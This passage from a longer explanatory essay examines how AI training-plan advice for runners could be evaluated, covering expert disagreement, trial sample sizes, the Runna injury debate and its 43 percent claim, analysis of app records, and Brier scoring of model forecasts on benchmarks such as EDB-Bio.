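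*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin lesions, gives the defenders some support because it compared agreement with a reference diagnosis. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, viewed 190 images that neural networks had consistently misdiagnosed and 80 that the networks had diagnosed correctly. Their agreement with one another was moderate on the easier images (kappa 0.456) and fell to 0.275 on the difficult ones, so a drop in agreement was a useful warning of error.

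It was not a sufficient warning, because agreement between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the reference diagnosis fell much further, from 0.61 to 0.08, which is close to chance. The two kinds of kappa aren't strictly comparable, and some of the images were too blurred for anyone to diagnose. But on the difficult images, the experts still agreed with one another noticeably more than they agreed with the reference, and asking more experts doesn't help if the same feature misleads them all.

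The defenders' reply therefore works best for gross errors, where coaches can point to a contradiction or an obvious danger. It is weaker for the 15 km run, which coaches might all find clearly too long because they learned the same rule. Their agreement would then look the same as agreement based on good evidence.

### Keeping the disagreement in the score

An evaluator can preserve the disagreement in a divided panel instead of reducing it to a single answer. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) scores models against the spread of expert opinion. If six of ten experts see a problem in an image, the image counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

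Suppose an app ranks plans from most to least risky, and a share $p_i$ of coaches considers plan $i$ too risky. The adapted version of the AUC is

$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{1}{n^+\,n^-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}p_j\,(1-p_i), \qquad n^+=\sum_i p_i,\quad n^-=\sum_i(1-p_i)$$

where $j<i$ means that the app ranked plan $j$ as riskier than plan $i$. Take three plans that 100, 60 and 40 percent of coaches consider too risky. Under majority voting, the first two count as risky and the third as safe. An app that ranks all three in that order has an AUC of 1, while an app that swaps the last two gets 0.5. With the soft version, the scores are 0.68 and 0.58. The penalty for the swap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, which seems fair when the coaches themselves were nearly evenly divided. (The best possible score is now below 1 because no ranking can satisfy coaches who disagree.)

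Lionetti and colleagues found that the change often reordered models on skin images and chest X-rays, and sometimes altered which one ranked first. The soft rankings were also more stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the experts' marks. That makes the method a better measure of how well a model matches expert opinion, but the opinion may still be wrong. In 2016, an app would have scored well by expressing about as much confidence in the acute:chronic ratio as the experts did.

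The evaluator also needs enough experts to measure the spread of opinion. If seven of ten coaches would shorten the 15 km run, the share among all similar coaches could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. If 70 of 100 would, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. The coaches should answer separately before any discussion, because if they must reach full agreement, their final answer won't show how divided they were at the start.

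Inviting both camps onto a panel is a further safeguard, but it isn't enough by itself. The 2016 panel included both Gabbett and Bahr, the critic of injury screening, and it still published a numerical limit. It had no member from the team that later criticized the ratio. An evaluator could let each camp write its own rubric and publish both scores. Averaging the 70 and 14 percent from the earlier pair of rubrics would give 42 percent, a score neither camp would defend.

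Giving both camps equal seats can create false balance if one is much smaller or has much weaker evidence. To avoid this, the evaluator can survey a broad sample of coaches to measure how common each view is, and ask the two camps only to write criteria and explain their reasons. Each camp could also predict how many injuries there will be among runners given the 13 km run and among those given the 15 km run. A trial would then test the experts' forecasts along with the app's advice.

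## Can outcome studies answer precisely enough and soon enough?

A trial comparing the 13 km run with the 15 km run would have to record enough injuries to detect a difference in risk, and finish while people were still using the version of the app it tested. Following runners for longer would record more injuries, but the developer would also have more time to change the app.

### How many runners a trial needs

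Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at 5 percent significance, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If a share $p_1$ of one group gets injured and a share $p_2$ of the other, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

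runners. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The gap between the groups matters most, because the formula squares it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runners.

The table applies the formula to two base rates. One is the 35 percent of Garmin-RUNSAFE runners who got injured over 18 months. The other comes from a study by HSS, a New York hospital, of 735 people training for the 2019 New York City Marathon. Over 16 weeks, 40 percent of them reported an injury, and 4.1 percent had one serious enough to keep them out of the race.

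| What the trial has to detect | Injured in each group | Runners per group |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth fewer injuries | 35% and 28% | 690 |
| The same benefit, but only 63% of it gets through | 35% and 30.6% | 1,775 |
| A small gap between two good advisers | 35% and 33% | 8,800 |
| A fifth fewer injuries in marathon training | 40% and 32% | 560 |
| A fifth fewer injuries that rule out the marathon | 4.1% and 3.3% | 8,300 |

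The 63 percent is the compliance figure from the Norwegian football trial. Poor adherence shrinks the gap between the groups, so the trial needs about $1/0.63^2$, or 2.5, times as many runners. If a quarter of the runners never report whether they got hurt, a trial that needs 690 per group has to recruit 920 per group.

Detecting a difference of two percentage points in injury rates between two good advisers would take 17,600 runners in total, more than three times the Garmin cohort. One runner could reasonably ignore a difference that small, but across a company's 2 million users it could mean 40,000 more injuries.

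A smaller trial that found no difference wouldn't show that the advisers were equally safe. With 690 runners per group, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so one adviser could be noticeably worse even if both groups had the same injury rate. If a new version is as safe as the old one, showing that it is no more than two points worse takes about 8,900 runners per group.

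Assigning whole teams or running clubs raises all these numbers. Members share a coach, a racing calendar and a local hill, so their injuries are partly alike and each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. If $m$ is the number of people in each club and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in injuries that comes from differences between clubs, the trial needs

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

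times as many people. The Norwegian teams averaged about 14 players. With $\rho = 0.05$, an invented but plausible value, the multiplier is 1.65. The 690 then becomes about 1,140 players, or 81 teams, in each group, and the 8,800 becomes about 14,500.

However large the clubs are, the trial would need at least $690 \times 0.05$, or about 35, clubs in each group. The Norwegian trial had 34 teams altogether. An app can usually avoid this requirement by assigning people individually, though friends who run together may end up following the same plan.

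### What changes while the trial runs

Most trials of training advice last a season, and publication takes longer. The Norwegian researchers followed the 2018 season and published in 2020. The experiment on medical advice from chatbots, published in 2026, tested models from 2024.

Chatbots change much faster than that. The swimming coaches graded race-day plans that GPT-5.2 generated in March 2026, and in April OpenAI published health benchmark results for GPT-5.4. A runner who started a 16-week plan in March would have raced in July on advice from a model that OpenAI had already superseded.

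An old result still has some value, since a new model may give much the same advice. But evaluators can't assume that it does, or that any change is an improvement. A newer model might ask about old injuries more often but also propose larger increases in distance. An evaluator could take an afternoon to compare the plans that both models write for the same imaginary runners. If the plans differ, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the old trial. Even if they are similar, this check would miss differences in how well the models persuade people to follow the plans.

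Running apps change too. Runna relaunched two beginner plans in February 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Runna revamps beginner plans with flexible guidance* (2026), and later relaunched its recovery plan for the weeks after a race, according to Endurance.biz. It also added controls for reducing a plan's intensity. A year-long trial that began in January would have tested several versions of the product and measured only their average effect.

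### Testing a rule instead of a model

A trial's result can stay useful as models change if the trial tests a rule that software can apply to any model's plans. For example, an app could cap each long run at 10 percent above the runner's longest run of the past 30 days. The result of the 2008 Dutch trial of the 10 percent rule is still relevant to apps that didn't exist then.

Such a trial doesn't test the rest of the advice, including whether the app detects that a runner has a sore Achilles tendon. A rule's effect can also depend on the model it is used with. If a new model rarely proposes big increases, a cap on them will have little effect.

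That also affects the sample size. Suppose the cap would change the plans of only a quarter of runners, and would lower their injury rate from 35 to 28 percent. The rate across all runners would fall only to 33.25 percent, and the trial would need about 11,500 runners per group. The evaluator can greatly reduce that number by having the software record, in both groups, when the cap would have applied, and then comparing only the affected runners. The trial would then need 690 affected runners per group, which means recruiting about 2,750 per group.

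### Randomising inside an app

A large app can easily recruit thousands of runners, which is hard for a university to do. The 17,600 runners needed to compare two good advisers are less than 1 percent of Runna's roughly 2 million monthly users. The app could automatically assign each runner to an adviser, log their runs and ask about injuries every week.

Enrolling more runners can also shorten a trial. Suppose the usual risk of injury is 2 percent a week and a better plan cuts it to 1.6 percent. A 16-week trial would need about 1,240 runners per group, and a four-week trial about 4,450. The shorter trial would finish before most developers replaced their model, but it would miss any injury that takes more than a month to develop, such as some stress fractures.

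An evaluator who relies on the company gives up some independence. The company controls the data and has a reason to publish only favorable results, so outsiders would need the trial to be publicly registered beforehand and would need access to the results. Users should also know that they are in an experiment and be able to decline.

Injuries are harder to record than runs. A runner who gets hurt may delete the app and stop answering questions. If one version upsets injured users more than the other, more of its users' injuries will go unrecorded and it will look safer. The company would have to contact people after they cancelled, which few app companies have much practice doing.

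### Assigning runs instead of runners

An app could also randomise the same person many times. Each time a plan called for a run more than 10 percent longer than any in the past month, the app would randomly assign the runner either that run or a shorter one. Frandsen and colleagues found a 64 percent higher injury rate for increases of 10 to 30 percent. If that association is entirely causal, and about one ordinary run in 320 leads to an injury, the trial would need roughly 16,000 runs in each group, which a large app could collect in days.

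The calculation assumes that any injury from a run appears before the next assignment. Injuries often appear later, so frequent randomisation has the same weakness here as an N-of-1 trial.

Researchers therefore tend to combine it with stand-in outcomes that change quickly, such as next-day soreness or whether someone completes the next session. A stand-in is useful only if advice that improves it also improves the outcome people care about, and a correlation between the two isn't enough to show that.

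An app can calculate the acute:chronic workload ratio at once, but treating a lower ratio as success assumes that lower ratios mean fewer injuries, which is the claim in dispute. An app that prescribes cautious weeks will produce low ratios whether or not anyone is safer. In the Garmin data, runners with higher ratios got injured less often, so a version of the app that produced lower ratios could conceivably do worse on injuries. Which version had the lower ratio might even depend on whether the app used the coupled or the uncoupled formula.

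Soreness is a better stand-in for injury, because supporters and critics of the ratio both care about it. But some soreness is a normal result of training, and an app that asks about pain more often will record more of it. An evaluator could use soreness to decide which rules to test in a full trial, without claiming that the best-performing rule prevents injuries.

### Trials that change as they go

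An adaptive trial uses early results to change its later stages. It can drop a version that is clearly worse, assign more runners to the one doing well, or add a new model when the developer releases it. This design suits a product that keeps changing, and it gives fewer people the worse advice.

The gain is smaller when outcomes are slow. If injuries take two months to appear, researchers must assign runners for two months without knowing which version is better. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, each at the 5 percent level, has about a 14 percent chance of finding one that isn't there. Correcting for this usually requires recruiting more people.

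Comparing a model added in October with one tested in April would also be a mistake, because runners train for different races in autumn, on darker and icier roads. The trial has to keep assigning some people to an unchanged plan throughout, so that each new model has a comparison group from the same weeks.

### The reports about Runna

People have argued about the safety of the running app Runna without any such comparison. According to the5krunner, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that physical therapists were seeing several Runna-related injuries a week. The common ones were stress fractures, shin splints and Achilles trouble, which runners often get by increasing their training too quickly. Runna responded with features that let users reduce the intensity of their plans.

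The argument soon spread to social media and other newspapers. *Have we reached peak runfluencer?* (Gray, 2026) describes the reaction when a running influencer got a stress fracture. Critics called the injury inevitable for someone running 100 km a week, while defenders replied that runners often get hurt on less without anyone hearing about it. The Times later reported complaints from coaches and physiotherapists, mostly about Runna. One coach said about a fifth of her clients were former app users, and a physiotherapist said about half of her new running clients had been following app plans.

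The London knee surgeon Gupte objects in *Do running apps cause injuries?* that these figures have no denominator, because nobody knows what share of uninjured runners use the same apps. If half the runners in a city use an app that has no effect on injuries, about half of the city's injured runners will use it too.

The point is easy to put into numbers. Let $q$ be the share of local runners who use apps and $s$ their share among the injured. If injured app users are as likely as other injured runners to visit this physiotherapist, then the risk for app users relative to everyone else is

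$$R = \frac{s/(1-s)}{q/(1-q)}$$

The physiotherapist's figure gives $s = 0.5$. The table shows what it implies for different values of $q$.

| Local runners who use apps | Risk for app users compared with others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times as high |
| 33% | Twice as high |
| 50% | The same |
| 60% | A third lower |

Finding that half of a physiotherapist's clients use running apps could therefore mean that the apps are dangerous, harmless or protective. The formula's assumption is also doubtful, because someone who pays $120 a year for a running app may be more willing to pay for physiotherapy.

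A popular app will also have many injured users whatever it advises. If only a quarter of Runna's monthly users trained in a given week and 2 percent of them got hurt, there would be 10,000 new injuries that week. Physical therapists would notice a pattern of injuries among Runna users long before anyone could tell whether the rate was unusual.

Another problem with the coach's figure is that, as Gupte points out, people often hire a coach because something else didn't work, so some clients are bound to be former app users. Nearly all the critics quoted were coaches, who compete with the app, and at least one was developing a rival product. They may still be right, and people who treat injured runners are well placed to spot a problem first.

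Gupte accepts some of the criticism. A plan based on a recent race time reflects fitness, which improves within weeks, while tendons and bones take months to adapt. The app may also not know about an old knee operation, although Runna has since added sign-up questions about past injuries. These are good reasons to suspect that some plans are too hard for some runners, but they don't show how many people get hurt.

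Gupte then concludes that for most runners the problem is a long run that "jumped too far", not the app. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Unlike the press reports, the Garmin study had a denominator, but it didn't randomise anyone, as Gupte acknowledges a few paragraphs earlier. The two explanations may also overlap, since an app can recommend the jump.

### The 43 percent claim

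When Runna announced a partnership with Loughborough University in the summer of 2026, its head coach, Steph Kessell, said that the injury rate its users report per 1,000 training hours was an estimated 43 percent below a 2015 benchmark. Endurance.biz's *Runna partners with Loughborough University to embed sports science into its platform* includes her statement, but the university's own announcement omits the figure.

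Runna has identified the benchmark as a meta-analysis in *Sports Medicine*, according to the5krunner's *Runna’s Loughborough review targets its injury-prone areas*. The meta-analysis, *Incidence of Running-Related Injuries Per 1000 h of running in Different Types* (2015), has two averages that could be the benchmark, one for novice and one for recreational runners. Runna hasn't said which it used. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean for people who train three hours a week for 16 weeks, if injuries occur at a steady rate.

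| Benchmark group | Benchmark injuries per 1,000 hours | Runna's implied rate | Runna users injured in 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice runners | 17.8 | 10.1 | 39% |
| Recreational runners | 7.7 | 4.4 | 19% |

The choice matters because Runna's users have mixed experience. The company told IT Brief New Zealand that nearly half of them consider themselves new or beginner runners. Beginners usually train less, so they might account for a third of the hours, in which case a matching blend of the two benchmarks would be about 11.1 injuries per 1,000 hours. Runna's rate would be 60 percent below that if the true figure is 4.4, but only 8 percent below it if the true figure is 10.1. If beginners did less than about a quarter of the hours, a rate of 10.1 would be above the blended benchmark. The actual benefit could therefore be larger than the company's headline claim, or there could be none.

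Different definitions of injury could also explain the gap. The studies in the meta-analysis defined injury differently, and their rates ranged from 2.5 to 33 injuries per 1,000 hours. In the later New York marathon data, counting only injuries that changed training at least moderately, rather than all reported injuries, cut the number of new injuries by 70 percent. If Runna defined injury more strictly when it asked its users than the older studies did, it could find a 43 percent reduction without having prevented any injuries.

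The hours pose a similar problem. The benchmark counts hours of running, while Runna's claim refers to hours of training, and its plans include strength work. If the company counted that work, a user who ran for three hours and lifted weights for one would contribute four hours. The extra hour would lower the injury rate by a quarter, even if the strength work had no effect on injuries.

Runna also relies on users to report their own injuries, and those who got hurt and cancelled may never have done so. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its injury question, the response rate, and separate results for beginners and experienced runners.

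It still wouldn't have a comparison group. People who choose a paid app in 2026 differ from those who joined running studies before 2015 in age, shoes, health and probably much else. Gupte describes the missing evidence as injury rates for similar runners over the same training block, some following the app and others following a magazine plan, a club schedule or a coach. Nobody has published these rates, so neither Runna nor its critics can show whether the app's users get hurt more or less often than other runners.

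### The Loughborough review and the November changes

Loughborough University describes its partnership with Runna as a commissioned review. Richard Blagrove, an exercise physiologist at the university, is leading it. He will check the way the plans increase pace and distance and schedule recovery against current research on load, intensity and recovery. Wareable's *Runna taps elite sports science to help keep runners healthy* calls the partnership a multi-year collaboration.

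A review of this kind can establish whether the plans match current knowledge, but not whether they reduce injuries. For training load, the reviewers will also have to decide which research to follow. In the university's announcement, Blagrove also says the partnership will offer a "best-in-class" experience that generic AI plans can't replicate. That is a lot to promise at the start of a review, and the university hadn't tested any AI plans against Runna's.

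Runna's first changes went live by 12 November 2026, according to the5krunner. Runna lengthened the period of easier training after its Holiday Mode, which people use when they take a break, and capped one session a week in seven-day plans. It also added Stanford Lifestyle Medicine as a second academic partner. ADSLZone's *La app más utilizada de Garmin para entrenar cambia por sorpresa* (2026) also reports a more gradual return from holidays and limits on seven-day plans.

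A slower return seems sensible, since Gupte had warned that a runner's plan may not allow for the training missed after two weeks off. But if Runna's injury rate falls in December, nobody will be able to tell whether the new Holiday Mode caused it. Many users will be running less after an autumn marathon, others will be beginners, and the app will have changed in several other ways.

Releasing a change to a random half of users first would avoid this problem. Suppose 5 percent of runners get injured in their first month back from a holiday, and the longer return lowers that to 4 percent. To detect that difference, Runna would need about 6,700 returning runners in each half, which an app of its size might find in one summer. If the change worked, the other half could get it a few months later.

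### Imitating a trial with app records

When a company hasn't randomised anything, an analyst can try to reconstruct a trial from its records by describing the ideal trial and then finding people in the records who fit it. For the 42 km week, the analyst would look for runners who had averaged 30 km a week, had no current pain and had a longest recent run of 12 km. The analyst would then count injuries over the next month in two groups, runners whose app planned a 15 km run and runners whose app planned a 13 km run.

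Follow-up has to start when the app delivers the plan, and the analyst has to group runners by the distance the app planned, not the distance they ran. If a runner assigned 15 km stops at 8 km because their Achilles tendon hurts, sorting by completed distance would count that injury among the short runs and make the 15 km plan look safer than it is.

The two groups will still differ, because apps don't assign long runs at random. For example, among 2,000 runners, the injury risk might be 5 percent for experienced runners and 10 percent for beginners, whichever plan they follow.

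| | Given 15 km | Injured | Given 13 km | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Beginners | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

The longer run appears to prevent a third of the injuries, although it has no effect on them. To correct this, the analyst weights each person by one divided by the chance that someone like them would get the plan they got. An experienced runner with a 15 km plan gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and a beginner with the same plan gets $1/0.2 = 5$. After weighting, both groups have the correct injury rate of 7.5 percent.

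App records have one advantage over a human coach's records. An algorithm chooses the plan using data the company already holds, so in principle an analyst can adjust for everything that influenced the choice. Kessell told Tom's Guide (*Runna just announced a new partnership*) that the app advises runners to slow down if they miss their pace targets. The app's records include those missed targets, whereas a coach's hunch that someone looks tired goes unrecorded.

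In practice, an outside analyst can't know which data Runna's algorithm uses, because Runna hasn't published how it works (the5krunner, 2026, *Is Runna AI?*). If the app slows down everyone who misses a target, the analyst also has no comparable runners who continued at the old pace. The analyst could instead compare people who only just missed the target with those who only just met it, but the answer would apply only to runners close to the target.

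Users can also change their training volume and difficulty at any time. Someone who picks the harder setting may be fitter, more stubborn or closer to a race, and the records won't contain the bad night's sleep or sore knee that led another runner to pick the easier one. Runna's "Not Feeling 100%" tool doesn't fill this gap. TechRadar describes it as covering illness, aches and busy weeks alike, and users can't enter days that have already passed, as a reviewer with flu found in Tom's Guide's *I’m deep into marathon training, fighting the flu*.

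Studies of app records conflict. HSS used Strava data and found that runners who avoided rapid increases in weekly mileage were less likely to get injured, but Frandsen and colleagues used Garmin data and found no relationship between week-to-week changes and injury. The studies differed in their runners, measures and length of follow-up, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Hidden differences between cautious and bold runners could also explain it.

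An analyst can calculate how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. To explain away a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 completely, a hidden factor needs to be linked to both the plan and the injury by a risk ratio of at least

$$RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

if both links are equally strong. For the 64 percent higher injury rate after a session spike, that is about 2.7. Racing might be a strong enough factor, but most everyday differences between runners would not be. For two good advisers with injury rates of 35 and 33 percent, links of only 1.3 would be enough. Slightly better sleep or slightly more experience among one app's users could produce the whole difference.

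Having a million users on each app would almost eliminate the margin of error around a two-point difference, but it wouldn't reduce the bias. App records are therefore most useful for detecting large harms, such as a plan that doubles the risk of injury. To compare two good plans, a company with records this detailed would do better to randomly assign them to runners who agree to take part.

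## Can stated uncertainty be scored while the dispute is open?

An evaluator can have the app estimate how likely each possible result of an upcoming training-load study is, then score those estimates when the results come out. An app that handles the evidence well should be able to make such estimates, and scoring them doesn't require a trial of the app itself.

### The Brier score

For $N$ forecasts, the Brier score is

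$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Suppose an adviser believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The score the adviser should expect is

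$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Only $(p-q)^2$ depends on what the adviser says, and it is smallest when $p=q$. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$ instead, an adviser who believed 60 percent would get the best expected score by claiming 100 percent. The logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, because the penalty is infinite if something the adviser called impossible happens.

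An adviser who always says 50 percent scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, since $(0.5-1)^2$ and $(0.5-0)^2$ are equal. This hedge avoids the worst scores but can't get a good one, and 0.25 is terrible when events are rare. About one run in 320 led to an injury in the Garmin-RUNSAFE data, so a watch that displayed a 0.3 percent risk before every run would score about 0.003 without using any information about the runner. A fair test compares an adviser's score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate.

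A good score takes more than calibration. Suppose three advisers each assess ten claims, five of which turn out to be true.

| Adviser | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 20% for the five true claims, 10% for the five false ones | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Useful | 80% for five claims, four of them true; 20% for five, one of them true | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

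The columns come from a standard way of splitting the score:

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of claims given probability $p_k$, $\bar o_k$ is the share of those claims that were true, and $\bar o$ is the share of all claims that were true. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate true claims from false ones. The timid adviser separates them perfectly but scores worse than the hedger, because the claims it rated at 20 percent were all true. The hedger is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell true claims from false ones.

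### Forecasting the next study

An evaluator can score an AI's stated uncertainty while the dispute is open by asking it what the next cohort study or trial will report. Both sides can agree on what the study reported, even though they don't accept a common test of whether a high acute:chronic ratio causes injury.

Suppose one adviser gives an 80 percent chance that a coming study will link a high ratio to more injuries, and another gives 50 percent. The study finds no link, so they score $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ and $(0.5-0)^2=0.25$. If it had found one, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.25.

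A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because an outcome correctly forecast at 80 percent still fails to occur one time in five. If 80 percent of such studies find a link, the adviser who says so has an 80 percent chance of beating the hedger on one question, 88 percent over ten and more than 99 percent over fifty. It takes more questions to distinguish advisers whose forecasts are closer together. Against a rival who always says 70 percent, the better adviser would still lose about one time in five after fifty questions. These figures also assume that each question concerns a separate study. Ten questions about one cohort provide less evidence than ten separate studies because they share the same runners and the same flaws.

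A question about the ratio has to specify the formula, the groups compared and the definition of injury, or the advisers will argue afterwards about who was right. It should also ask for the size of the effect, because small studies often miss real effects, and an adviser could do well on yes-or-no questions mainly by looking up how many runners each study recruited.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) offers a template. Language models wrote questions from the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, without seeing the results. Six models then forecast the effects with no web access. Each model was tested only on papers released after its training data ended, since it may have memorised the results of older ones. Of the 14,103 questions, 1,459 were kept. Most of the others were dropped because the papers reported no single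 result that matched them. An evaluator of running advice should expect to lose a similar share.

On the newest papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. The six models also gave ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results. For five of them, the ranges contained 75 to 83 percent, so their stated uncertainty was about right.

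Models have been less well calibrated on laboratory science. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14 to 26 percent correctly and human experts about 20 percent. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models were right about 20 percent of the time however confident they were. Progress between models doesn't easily explain the contrast with economics, because Claude Opus 4.5 was in the laboratory test and Opus 4.6 was among the well-calibrated models in Vivalt's. The subject and the type of question probably matter more, so a good record in another subject is weak evidence that an app's probabilities about running injuries are sound.

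Scoring forecasts doesn't always require a new study. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory results. The Aarhus team can't share its runners' data, but it could collect forecasts of the results of an analysis it hasn't yet run, then run the analysis and release the scores within days. The results would still have the weaknesses of observational data.

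### EDB-Bio

EDB-Bio, a benchmark released in October 2026, tests whether models can weigh mixed evidence and put a probability on the conclusion. Igoe, Grand and colleagues built it from real data in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, 2026). Each case gives the model a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, and the model must state the probability that a held-out result supports the hypothesis.

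In one case, the question is whether the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. The evidence includes a lung cell line in which the drug lowered the gene's activity and a skin cell line in which the drug raised it by a similar amount. A runner's app has much the same problem when footballers with high ratios get injured more often and recreational runners with high ratios get injured less often.

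The researchers balanced the hypotheses so that half were supported, which means a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows results on 6,000 test cases. The researchers made Ibis0 by training the open model Qwen3 on proper scoring rules.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
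| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, before training | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability at once | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with a numerical output instead of text | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Like the timid adviser, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses well but gave probabilities that were too low. Neither beat the constant forecast overall.

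Part of the reason may be that the test was balanced so that half the hypotheses were true. In the raw data on drugs and on gene dependency, fewer than one result in ten was positive, and a model that applied that base rate would give probabilities that were too low for the balanced test. The catalogue of genetic variants consists mostly of positive findings, and Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on it, with a score of 0.202. But telling the models to start from 50 percent improved calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the base rate can't be the whole explanation. An evaluator who writes questions about training load should still tell forecasters how the questions were chosen.

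The rescaled column shows how much of the problem came from the scale of the probabilities. Igoe and colleagues fitted a simple correction to each model's probabilities, using other cases with known answers. The correction brought both frontier models well below 0.25 and barely changed their rankings. Training load research has few resolved questions on which to fit such a correction.

For the versions of Ibis0 that state a probability in words, the reward for each answer was $1-(p-o)^2$, so honest probabilities paid best. The numerical version used a logarithmic score. All three beat the constant forecast in every area. (Some test results had appeared as background evidence in the training data, including 53 percent of those on genetic variants, but removing them changed the average Brier scores by no more than 0.005.)

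Training also reduced the models' overreaction to new evidence, though every model still changed its probability by more than the outcomes justified. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, made changes about eight times too large, while the version of Ibis0 that answers at once came close to the right size. Overreaction would matter for a running app whenever a study as striking as the Garmin cohort appears. Good calibration can also help researchers choose what to study next. When Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's. Asking Ibis0 directly to pick an experiment gave no such advantage.

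When Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in resolution, the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier scores were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so it beat a constant forecast of 50 percent in only one area. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every area were true. Training a model on cancer biology might therefore keep it from being overconfident about running injuries, but it wouldn't help the model tell which claims about them are true.

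### Predicting a biased study

The main objection to scoring forecasts of studies is that someone can correctly predict the result of a biased study. A forecaster who expected sore runners to cut their distance could have predicted the inverse relationship in the Garmin data without believing that a high ratio protects anyone. Forecasters could therefore score well by understanding how researchers study injuries, without understanding the injuries themselves.

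In *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) repeated 25 sports science experiments that had reported significant effects in leading journals. Only seven, or 28 percent, held up in direction, significance and size, although about 81 percent of published studies in the field report positive results. Suppose one adviser gives every new hypothesis an 81 percent chance and another gives it 28 percent. Their expected Brier scores depend on whether the evaluator counts a positive published result or a successful replication as the outcome.

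| Adviser says | If the outcome is the first published result | If the outcome is a replication |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 28% | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The adviser who does better on published results does much worse on replications. With only 25 experiments, the true replication rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 48 percent, but the order in the table would not change within that range.

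Asking only about preregistered studies, whose plans were recorded before the data came in, helps less than one might hope. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024, of which 10 percent were preregistered. Among studies that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45 percent of those that were preregistered and 57 percent of those that were not. But of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none. An evaluator should therefore write the question from the registration and check that the paper reports the planned analysis. "Will the study find any link?" is a poor question because the answer can depend on the analysis, as it did when Dalen-Lorentsen analyzed one dataset in many ways.

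Asking about randomised trials is a stronger remedy, because soreness can't influence which group a runner joins. Asking about both a cohort and a trial is better still. Suppose a supporter of the ratio gives a 70 percent chance that the next cohort will link high ratios to injury and a 60 percent chance that a trial of capping the ratio will reduce injuries. A critic gives 50 and 10 percent. If the cohort finds a link and the trial finds no benefit, the supporter's average score is 0.225 and the critic's is 0.13. The supporter forecast the cohort result better but scored worse overall because they treated the association as a cause.

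Trials have drawbacks as a source of questions, and there are few of them. A trial can fail because participants didn't follow the programme, so the evaluator should also ask for a forecast of adherence. Trials that find no effect may also go unpublished. If the evaluator scores only published results, advisers who correctly forecast no effect will get no credit for some of those forecasts. Choosing trials from a public registry and asking the researchers for the results would reduce this problem.

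### Scores that need no outcome

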